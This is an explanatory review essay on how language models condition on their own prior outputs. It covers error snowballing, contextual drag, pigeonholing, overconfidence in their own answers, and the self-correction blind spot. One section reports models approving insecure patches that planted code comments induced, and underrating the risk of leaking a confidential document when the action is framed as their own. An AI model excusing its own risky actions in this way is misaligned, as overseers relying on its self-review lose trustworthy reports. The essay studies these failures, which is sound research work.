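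A full repair also requires the model to distinguish its own words from other people's, since only other people's words are evidence. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating the two as entirely different symbols. They compare this to the hypothesis that the brain sends the senses a copy of each command to the muscles, which would explain why people can't tickle themselves. In a chat, role labels could mark the difference. A model that fully learned to make this distinction would treat an answer under the assistant's label as weaker evidence than the same answer from a knowledgeable user. So this repair can't explain why a model would be more confident in an answer labelled as its own.

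### A choice that exists once it is written

A model is sometimes right to treat its own words as settling a question. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same result if the action itself determines the fact, as it would if the prize always went into whichever box the player opened. Similarly, saying "I choose option 8" makes option 8 the choice, whereas a model that answers "No" when asked whether a number is prime has no effect on the number.

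Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether models make a secret choice before they write it down. Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B were told to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The software inserted that reply, added some scripted questions and answers, and then asked which option the model had chosen.

The models spread their answers over the ten options. Since the transcript before the question was the same every time, they could not have held a different secret in each game. When the system message stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. They also reported the number listed beside it in all 160 cases.

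In another version, the model's choice came from sampling, and the software then placed it in the conversation. The model stuck to that choice in about 99% of cases. Baldelli and colleagues found something similar in Hangman. They made several copies of an unfinished game. In one copy they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret word was a different one that also fitted the game so far. Ordinary chat models of every size failed to stick to a single word, but models with private notes that lasted between turns could stick to one.

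So at least in these games, a model has no commitment to protect, even a private one, until the choice enters the context. This fits the conditioning account well, but it doesn't refute the motive account, since a drive to appear consistent also needs something to be consistent with. In the 99.9% result, the model correctly reported the choice stated in the system message, which isn't a sign of stubbornness or self-delusion.

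The models' explanations are closer to self-delusion. When Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen an option, they justified whichever option sampling had produced. People who choose something usually have a reason, so a model that predicts human text will give one even if the choice was random. However, the question required a sentence starting "I chose index N because", which left the models little room to say they had no reason.

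### How prediction can imitate ownership

In the prize-or-frog game, it doesn't matter whose action the model sees, as long as it treats the actor as an expert, but in conversations the speaker matters because θ includes the speaker's own opinions. If Anna says that chess is a sport, this is good evidence of what she will say next, but weaker evidence of what Ben will say, since he may disagree.

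People also seem to stand by their own statements more than by other people's, and a model that has learned this can use role labels to tell which speaker it is continuing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people repeat a view they have already stated 90% of the time and agree with a view someone else has stated 60% of the time. A perfect predictor of these people would give the view a probability of 90% if the earlier statement was labelled as its own and 60% if it was labelled as someone else's. The 30-point gap would come entirely from accurate prediction. Researchers who find that a model favours answers labelled as its own therefore have to show that the preference goes beyond imitation of human speakers before they attribute it to a motive.

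## How mistakes spread across the turns of a conversation

The false factorizations supported a wrong answer to the same question. In a longer conversation, having its own earlier errors in the context can also make a model more likely to fail at later steps that it would otherwise get right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

### Adding numbers for 100 turns

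Sinha and colleagues wanted a task that was long but very easy. They gave models a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user sends a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both words is 57. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

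Suppose a model gets every turn right with the same probability, p. Its chance of a flawless record then drops to 50% after H turns:

H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

If a model has a 99% chance of getting each turn right, regardless of earlier turns, its chance of a flawless record falls to 50% after about 69 turns. Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models without written reasoning, and five of them were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless record fell below 50% within 15 turns, because the models became less accurate on individual turns as the conversation went on.

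Length alone could cause this, since models often do worse with long contexts. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's replies in the history with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline since the first turn must come from length if every reply in the history is correct. Because the length stays the same, any further decline as the share of wrong replies rises must come from the errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it kept falling as the researchers added errors.

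*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar experiment within single long answers. Changing how much of a model's earlier text was correct changed the accuracy of what it wrote next, and length had a separate effect. The accuracy of the whole earlier text mattered about twice as much as the accuracy of the last ten facts.

### Why more errors are not a defence

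Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is wrong. A model could therefore stay consistent with a wrong total and still have every later turn counted as correct. New errors don't support the earlier ones, so a tendency to stay consistent is a poor explanation for the new errors.

A model could also lose marks for correcting a wrong total to the true one. But at turn 100 this would mean adding 100 numbers at once, and without written reasoning, even the largest models in the study could not reliably add more than six in one turn.

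The conditioning account explains the errors more easily. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model produces the most likely continuation, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the hidden fact is how good the writer is at sums, and every wrong total is evidence that the writer is bad at them. A predictor that works this way would estimate the writer's skill from the whole transcript, which may be why the accuracy of the whole text mattered more than that of the last ten facts.

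### What size and thinking change

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history had no errors. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors. This makes sense if self-conditioning comes from predicting the context well, because larger models are better at that.

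Thinking before answering made a much bigger difference. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were about as accurate when all the earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The models' training rewarded them for solving tasks, which may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever is in the context. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have approached each turn afresh, and their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

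Gemma3 models still made more errors after a faulty history when they reasoned step by step and their earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. Asking models to check their previous total first gave mixed results. It helped Gemma3 in early turns, but the checks filled the context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors during the checks. Deleting all but the most recent turns was cruder but worked better for Gemma3-12B, and the model stayed accurate for longer when fewer turns were kept.

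Errors do not accumulate in every long task. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same Qwen3 models that fail to keep a running total can accurately keep a counter that only goes up by one. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) argues against pessimism about long tasks, citing a calculation with 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. It makes the basic operations reliable by running each one several times and taking the most common result. If few errors enter the context, the model has few to condition its later outputs on.

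Causes are harder to identify in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classifies 6,967 mistakes by agents that write software or operate computers. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Many of the mistakes that followed from earlier ones may have a mundane cause. An agent that has edited the wrong file will go on to make mistakes about that file, regardless of what its past errors suggest about its competence.

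### Failed drafts that shape the next attempt

The thinking models in the adding task could ignore their earlier answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a reasoning model has to read a failed attempt at the problem it is trying to solve. They tested 11 models on eight sets of problems: four from mathematics competitions, two of general questions (GPQA and MMLU-Redux), one of computer code and one of number puzzles. They tested the proprietary models only on the mathematics.

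Cheng and colleagues gave models problems with a wrong solution labeled as a draft. The models had to check the draft step by step, judge it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. They also received the same problems without a draft. A wrong draft typically lowered the open models' scores by 10 to 20 percentage points in mathematics, and often by more on the other tasks. On problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, GPT-5's score fell from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 99%.

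Perhaps the models simply hadn't noticed that the draft was wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested this by stating repeatedly in the prompt that the draft was incorrect. They also went back to the original runs and picked out those in which the model had itself judged the draft incorrect. These are the open models' results on the same competition:

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, prompt says so | Wrong draft, model judged it wrong |
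|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 27% | 34% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% | 77% | 86% |
| Nemotron-7B | 63% | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 43% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 34% | 34% | 46% |

Model families differ greatly in how well they recover from a wrong draft. Nvidia's Nemotron models regained most of their accuracy when told in the prompt that the draft was wrong, and did better than with no draft when they had recognized this themselves. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal accuracy in both cases. The second case favors the models, because a model that spots the error in a draft probably understands the problem better than usual, yet GPT-OSS-20B still did badly. The competition set has only 21 problems.

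The results also depend on the task. On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored higher when given a draft labelled as wrong than when given no draft. The questions are multiple-choice, so the label may have helped by ruling out an option.

To see what the models took from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They represented each attempt as a tree of operations and measured the difference between two attempts by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote solutions closer to it than those they wrote from scratch. This was still true when the researchers removed a line that allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. It was also generally true when a model had judged the draft wrong, although five of the six models were then within four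 points of their normal accuracy.

These models had rejected the drafts and were trying to do better, so they were not defending them. In many cases they hadn't written the drafts, which came from the three open models that did best on each task. GPT-OSS-20B was never one of the three, so it read only other models' drafts in these tests, yet its performance still dropped more than that of most models.

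A model's own attempts can have the same effect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its latest answer, its accuracy gradually declined, whereas a majority vote among independent attempts improved it. Cheng and colleagues trained the model to start afresh whenever it found an error in a draft. On one competition, this raised its accuracy with a wrong draft from 18% to 41%, compared with 52% when it had no draft. On another, the gain was only two points. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. Drawing on earlier work usually helps, which may be why models learn to do it so thoroughly.

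### Errors from the user and from the assistant

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared errors introduced by the user with errors attributed to the assistant. In one version, the user asks a question and adds a wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is…"). In the other, one or more earlier assistant messages give the wrong answer, and the user asks the question again without comment. The researchers call it pigeonholing when such contexts confine a model to a few answers, often wrong ones.

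Researchers gave seven small open models difficult science questions with four options and planted one of the three wrong answers, chosen at random, in the conversation. They then counted how often each model's wrong answers matched the planted one. A model that ignored the planted answer would match it in a third of its wrong answers by chance. After two assistant messages with the error, the models matched it in 45% to 87% of their wrong answers. After ten, every model was above 75%, and two were above 98%. After a single suggestion by the user, the rate ranged from 35%, barely above chance, to 89%.

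Since the errors were random, the model probably wouldn't have made most of them by itself. Nam and colleagues also report that being able to answer a question well gave a model little protection against errors in the context. This is true of most of the small models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy with errors in the context correlated fairly strongly with accuracy without them.

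The researchers measured confidence by asking each question 50 times and calculating the entropy of the answers:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. Entropy is 2 bits if the model spreads its answers evenly over the four options, and zero if it always gives the same one. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy fell from 0.58 to 0.09 after two wrong assistant messages and to 0.02 after five. For Gemma2-9B, it fell from 0.86 to zero after ten. A user's error had less regular effects. It left Gemma2-2B's entropy at 0.90, about where it started, but lowered Qwen2.5-3B's from 0.64 to 0.03.

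Entropy also fell when the planted answers were correct, so models converge on answers in the context whether or not they are true. Lower entropy indicates confidence only in the sense that a model gives the same answer more consistently. A model may copy an option without assigning it a higher probability of being correct.

If models were loyal to their own words, errors under the assistant's label should do more damage than the user's. On questions of fact, they mostly did not. These are the average scores of three small models on six benchmarks:

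| Model | No error | One assistant error | Five assistant errors | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 48% | 38% | 28% |
| Gemma2-2B | 41% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 59% | 49% | 50% |

A single error by the user harmed all three models more than a single error by the assistant. Results were similar for the larger models on problems about shapes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 percentage points after two wrong assistant messages and 16 after one wrong suggestion by the user. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about the same amount in both cases.

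The results for opinions were different. Nam and colleagues asked the three larger models about 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. The models took the side they usually rejected in under 5% of answers by default, in 18% when the user supported that side, and in 28% when two earlier assistant messages had supported it. This could be a sign of loyalty to the earlier messages, or just of accurate prediction, since opinions, unlike answers to questions about shapes, depend on the speaker.

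Other differences confound both comparisons. In the comparison of opinions, the assistant's opinion appeared twice and the user's once. In the comparison of errors, the user's error came in the same message as the final question and was phrased as a suggestion, which assistant training may have taught models to accept. The assistant's error came in an earlier turn, and the user's repeated question may have implied that the answer was wrong.

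### Errors that pass between agents

In some systems, one agent introduces an error and another receives it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four agents that analyse company finances. They planted 346 false figures at the first stage. Later agents used the figures in calculations, turned the results into prose and approved the conclusions. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% at the fourth, and 23.7% reached the final output undetected.

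These numbers measure how well the errors were hidden, not how strongly any agent held to them. A false revenue figure is easy to check against the accounts, but much harder to spot once an agent has turned it into a sentence about healthy growth. When Singh and Pawar checked the work each time it passed from one agent to the next, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when they checked only at the end. *The Hallucination Snowball* covers only agents working in a straight chain, with figures that were off by 15% to 40%, so the rates may be quite different in other systems.

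The later agents had no earlier statement of their own to defend, and neither did GPT-OSS-20B when it followed other models' drafts. Errors can therefore spread without a model defending its own words. Such defense isn't needed to explain why errors spread in a single model's conversation, though it could add to the effect. Sinha and colleagues planted all their errors under the assistant's label, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the same errors would have done less harm under another label. Cheng and colleagues presented every draft as part of the user's message and did not report separate results for models that read their own drafts. Experiments that come closer to changing only the label find that models correct errors in outside text more often than the same errors in their own text. The presence of an error in the context would not by itself produce this gap.

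## Higher confidence in answers labelled as the model's own

The label on an answer can also affect a model's confidence in it, whether the answer is right or wrong. In psychology, choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* describes tests of 19 models on tasks adapted from research on people. The models sometimes judged options in ways that favoured their initial choice.

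People remember what they chose, so an experimenter can't easily find out how they would judge the same options without that memory. A model's memory of its choice is in its context, so an experimenter can delete that memory.

### The first answer, shown or hidden

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and the model answered with a letter. The researchers then gave it a second prompt containing the question, its answer and a new user message that asked for a final answer. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, while in the other half the researchers replaced the letter with "xx" and said so in the user message.

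The user's message also described a fictional adviser, presented as another language model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy as one of six levels from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers made the adviser's answer agree with Gemma's first answer, contradict it or appear only as "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

The researchers did not ask the model how confident it was. They took the scores it gave to the letters a and b immediately after the words "My answer is:", and turned them into probabilities:

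confidence in a = e^(s(a) ÷ τ) ÷ [e^(s(a) ÷ τ) + e^(s(b) ÷ τ)]

Here s(a) and s(b) are the two scores, and τ is a temperature that makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value at which confidence best matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions. They then tracked confidence in the option the model had picked first, even if it later switched.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, including no advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The model changed visible answers only when given contrary advice, and then it changed 39.2% of them, compared with 85.0% of hidden answers. The averages imply that it changed about one in eight hidden answers without advice, which must be due to random sampling and the different wording of the prompt.

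Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer added no new information about the city, since the model had produced it from the same question. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's confidence was almost exactly right on average.

The higher confidence and the lower rate of changes are less independent than they seem. Confidence here is the probability of writing the same answer letter again, so anything that makes the model repeat the letter will produce both results. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that token probabilities track evidence and correctness, while the confidence that models state in words is closer to a readiness to commit. But a letter's presence in the context could raise its probability without raising the model's estimate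 that it is correct.

### Copying, context or ownership

To test whether the model was simply copying, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a question the model always answered correctly, and then presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it must have looked at the question again. This doesn't rule out copying in harder cases, where the model is unsure and has little else to rely on. The model also kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although these figures average over all kinds of advice, some of which may have supported the wrong answer.

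The model changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%), even when the prompt also contained the facts. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt to test another possible explanation, that models trust text in the context more than what they learned in training.

In the control most directly relevant to ownership, the user's message attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The effect disappeared, and the model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

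An ideal reasoner would have done the reverse, because only the other model's answer is a second opinion.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, which would support the motive account. But they also suggest that a visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that led to it. This explanation is close to the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, and requires no drive. It could also explain why the effect disappeared, because an answer from a source of unknown accuracy is weak evidence. An experimenter could test the two explanations by stating that the other model is as accurate as Gemma, which got about 76% of such questions right. If the effect still didn't appear, ownership would be a better explanation than reliability. Even then, Gemma might only be imitating human speakers.

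The ownership effect also appears in other experimental designs. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user, whether or not the answers were correct. The experiments covered three benchmarks and three ways of measuring confidence. When the researchers presented a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model was, its confidence matched its accuracy better, so relabelling answers this way may be a practical remedy.

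### Giving way to contrary advice

The same models that stuck to their visible answers also gave contrary advice far too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues compared them with an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the confidence in the first answer and r is the adviser's accuracy, then with two options:

confidence after contrary advice = p × (1 − r) ÷ [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × r]

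For example, a reasoner who is 80% confident in an answer and hears a contrary one from an adviser with 70% accuracy should become 63% confident and keep the answer. When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should have under the rule. At that rate, its confidence in this example would fall to 37% and it would switch answers. Supportive advice changed its confidence by only 1.1 times as much as it should have.

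When an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed with a hidden answer, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%. The prompt stated that 50% was random chance, so the adviser should have had no influence.

Part of the difference between contrary and supportive advice may come from the limits of the confidence scale. A model that is already 80% confident can gain at most 20 points but lose up to 80. If it gave all advice twice the proper weight, contrary advice in the example above would move it 2.2 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, and supportive advice only 1.5 times as far. This difference is smaller than the one in the experiment, so the scale probably does not explain all of the experimental difference.

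The table shows how far the models' final confidence in their first answer was from the ideal. Positive numbers mean overconfidence and negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Model | Hidden answer, no advice | Visible answer, no advice | Hidden answer, contrary advice | Visible answer, contrary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
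| GPT-4o | −0.15 | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

In the Gemma models, the two errors roughly cancelled out when the model could see its answer and then received contrary advice. GPT-4o changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones after contrary advice. It was also underconfident when its answer was hidden and it received no advice, so some of the apparent boost from seeing its answer may reflect an unusual loss of confidence when the transcript contained "xx". OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones, so reasoning did not remove the bias.

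It is hard to think of a single motive that would predict both the stubbornness and the yielding. A drive to be consistent should make a model discount contrary advice, but Gemma 3 12B gave such advice about twice its proper weight even when it could see its own answer, after accounting for the boost in confidence from seeing that answer. A desire to please would explain the yielding, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made models too deferential. But that desire would not explain why a model becomes more confident in its answer when nobody has commented on it. A desire to *look* right comes closer, since a model with that motive might hold firm until a credible source disagreed, but it would not explain yielding to an adviser that performs at chance.

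In the hidden condition, the model's first answer was not in the context, so the model could not detect whether the adviser was contradicting that answer. It had only the adviser's choice, an option to which it assigned a lower probability. Discomfort at being contradicted therefore does not explain why the model overreacted.

Kumaran and colleagues propose two mechanisms, one that preserves consistency and one that makes models oversensitive to contradiction. The conditioning account can explain both results without assuming a drive for consistency. A speaker usually repeats an answer when nothing suggests it is wrong, and often changes it when someone reports a different answer and invites a change. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the account did not predict that contrary advice would have 2.6 times its proper effect rather than half of it.

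### How models rate their own work

Models are increasingly asked to check their own work, for instance by reviewing code before it goes into a product. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate such work from 0 to 10. In the same-turn format, a model wrote something and rated it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the work appeared in an earlier assistant turn and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline, the same work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation, with no attribution to the model.

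For one task, the models wrote patches for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which patches worked. The researchers measured the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The models mainly became more lenient towards patches that failed. When GPT-5 rated its own code, for example, the ratings of its failing patches rose more than those of its working ones.

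The researchers also hid comments in code that encouraged the models to write insecure patches, and kept the cases where the models did so. The models then rated these patches as less risky when the conversation presented the patches as their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve them. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts this large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

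The format that produced the stronger bias varied by task. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest within the same turn, and the patch ratings are consistent with this. But approvals of insecure code and ratings of essays shifted more in the previous-turn format. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer had no consistent effect on its bias.

The bias also depended on who had actually produced the work. When the researchers put another model's code into the assistant's turn, the ratings rose much less, and often not at all. This suggests that the bias was not simply due to a harsher baseline prompt, which should have lowered the ratings of any model's code. When essays the models had not written were presented as their own, seven of the ten models rated them more harshly on average. Gemma 3 27B was 2.42 points harsher, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 0.74 points more lenient.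 However, in another test with outside material, which used simulated phishing emails and other computer scams, models still underrated the risk of actions attributed to them.

For code, then, the assistant's label alone was usually not enough, and the model also had to have written the text itself. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognize their own work. This result fits a motive to protect one's own actions better than a general habit of approving anything labelled as the assistant's. But a model also tends to assign high probability to its own writing, and a favourable verdict may be a more likely continuation when the preceding turn reads like something the model would write.

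### Stating who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit statements of authorship. They kept an insecure patch in the user's message and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another. The researchers conclude that ownership implied by the structure of the conversation matters much more than explicit statements.

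*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the study, ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The elements were ready-made sentences, so the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

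Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little. Kimi K2.6, for instance, rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but most of the other models also rated them highly. For every quality, at least 81% of the two excluded judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

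The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally and described each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". These are the average ratings:

| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed ratings by about 0.4 points, while the actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, "own" labels raised scores and "other" labels lowered them, so the effect comes partly from judges marking down answers attributed to others, not only from favouring answers attributed to themselves.

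The conflict with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it looks. A difference of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. A stated label may well have a modest effect in both cases, one that is easier to see in matters of taste and that the larger effect of conversational structure can hide. In the latitude experiment, a sentence attributing the answer to another model removed the whole effect, although the answer apparently remained in the assistant's turn. A stated label may be more effective at stopping a model from treating an answer as its own than at making it do so.

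Chae and colleagues had good reason to avoid model names, since a name can itself affect ratings. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the label "Claude" raised a text's ratings and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written or was judging the text. Claude therefore seemed to favour its own texts and Gemini to underrate its own, but both may have been responding to the names' reputations.

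### Responsibility for a failing decision

A bias towards one's own choices would do the most harm if it led a model to keep investing in a failure. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, people were most likely to put more money into a company's failing division if they had chosen to invest in it themselves.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 30 biases in 20 models, includes an early test of whether models stick more to decisions attributed to them. The researchers described a past business decision and evidence that it had been a mistake, then asked the model how inclined it was to change the decision. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to someone else. On a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.12, meaning it was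 slightly more committed to decisions described as its own. This effect was weak compared with its score of 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. In one version, the model chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research. In the other, it took over from a predecessor who had made that choice. It then learned how the division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. There were 500 trials for each combination. The table shows the average amount that went to the division that had received the first investment:

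| Who made the first investment | Division did badly | Division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Responsibility had a small effect in the opposite direction from Staw's result. The model gave a failing division about half a million dollars less if it had chosen the division itself. After a good outcome, responsibility made no reliable difference. When the model had made the choice, the researchers also told it that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. These warnings may have made it more cautious, so the difference in funding isn't necessarily due to responsibility.

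Tests of sunk costs, which vary past spending but not responsibility, also show little effect on what models decide. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that money already spent made almost no difference to whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B continued a project with poor prospects, whereas in people the effect is about 35 percentage points. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) measured probabilities as well as decisions. The model it studied, Jev, refused to invest every time in 2,000 responses, but past spending raised the probability it gave to investing by 5 to 9 points. Past spending can therefore make a model slightly more inclined to continue without changing any of its decisions, and tests that record only the final choice, like Barkett and colleagues', may miss this.

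Barkett and colleagues did observe escalation in two other settings. When two copies of the model discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say. These figures need checking, because the paper also gives the same two percentages as the average share of the money that went to one of the divisions. It reports an overall average share of 48.7%, which is impossible for two groups of almost the same size.

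In the other setting, the model played a finance executive who had championed a now-failing division for over 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's university education. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. A man in that position might well do the same, so the behaviour fits Shanahan and colleagues' proposal that models play characters. He also had a financial reason to support the division, unrelated to consistency. Because no version gave the same troubles to an executive who had *not* championed the division, the result doesn't show whether responsibility contributed.

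## Errors that models correct in others' text but not in their own

A model that rates its own work too generously may also leave the mistakes in it uncorrected. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented identical errors in two places. In the internal condition, the assistant's turn already contains a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" to the question of what 1 + 1 is, and the model continues from there. In the external condition, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, it evidently has the knowledge it needs. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot:

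blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of cases where the model reaches the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%. The figure is zero if the model does equally well in both conditions, and negative if it does better with errors in its own turn.

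Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had written a mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models had really made. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average accuracy of the open models, including a condition in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error:

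| Questions | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School maths | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder maths | 20% | 62% | 50% |

Recovery rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, recovered from fewer than 1%.

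### Stopping without a correction

In Tsui's example, the model ends its turn after the answer that 1 + 1 is 3, without arguing for it. The answer looks complete and nobody has asked for anything more, so stopping is a likely continuation. When the error is in the user's message, the model still has to write a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role label from that of the error's position in the conversation, and so draws conclusions about roles rather than authorship.

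Asking a model for a verdict may matter as much as whether the text is labeled as its own. Khullar and colleagues always asked for one, and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished GPT-5's working patches from its failing ones almost perfectly (0.99 out of 1), even when the patches appeared in the assistant's turn. So a model can accurately judge outside work that is presented as its own, at least when asked to.

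The size of the blind spot also depends on which errors are planted. Tsui took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. In the rest, they may have lacked the necessary knowledge, in which case changing the label would not help. The 64.5% figure therefore measures how label and position affect errors a model can correct, and is a poor guide to how many everyday errors models would correct if someone else presented them.

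### Why "Wait" helps

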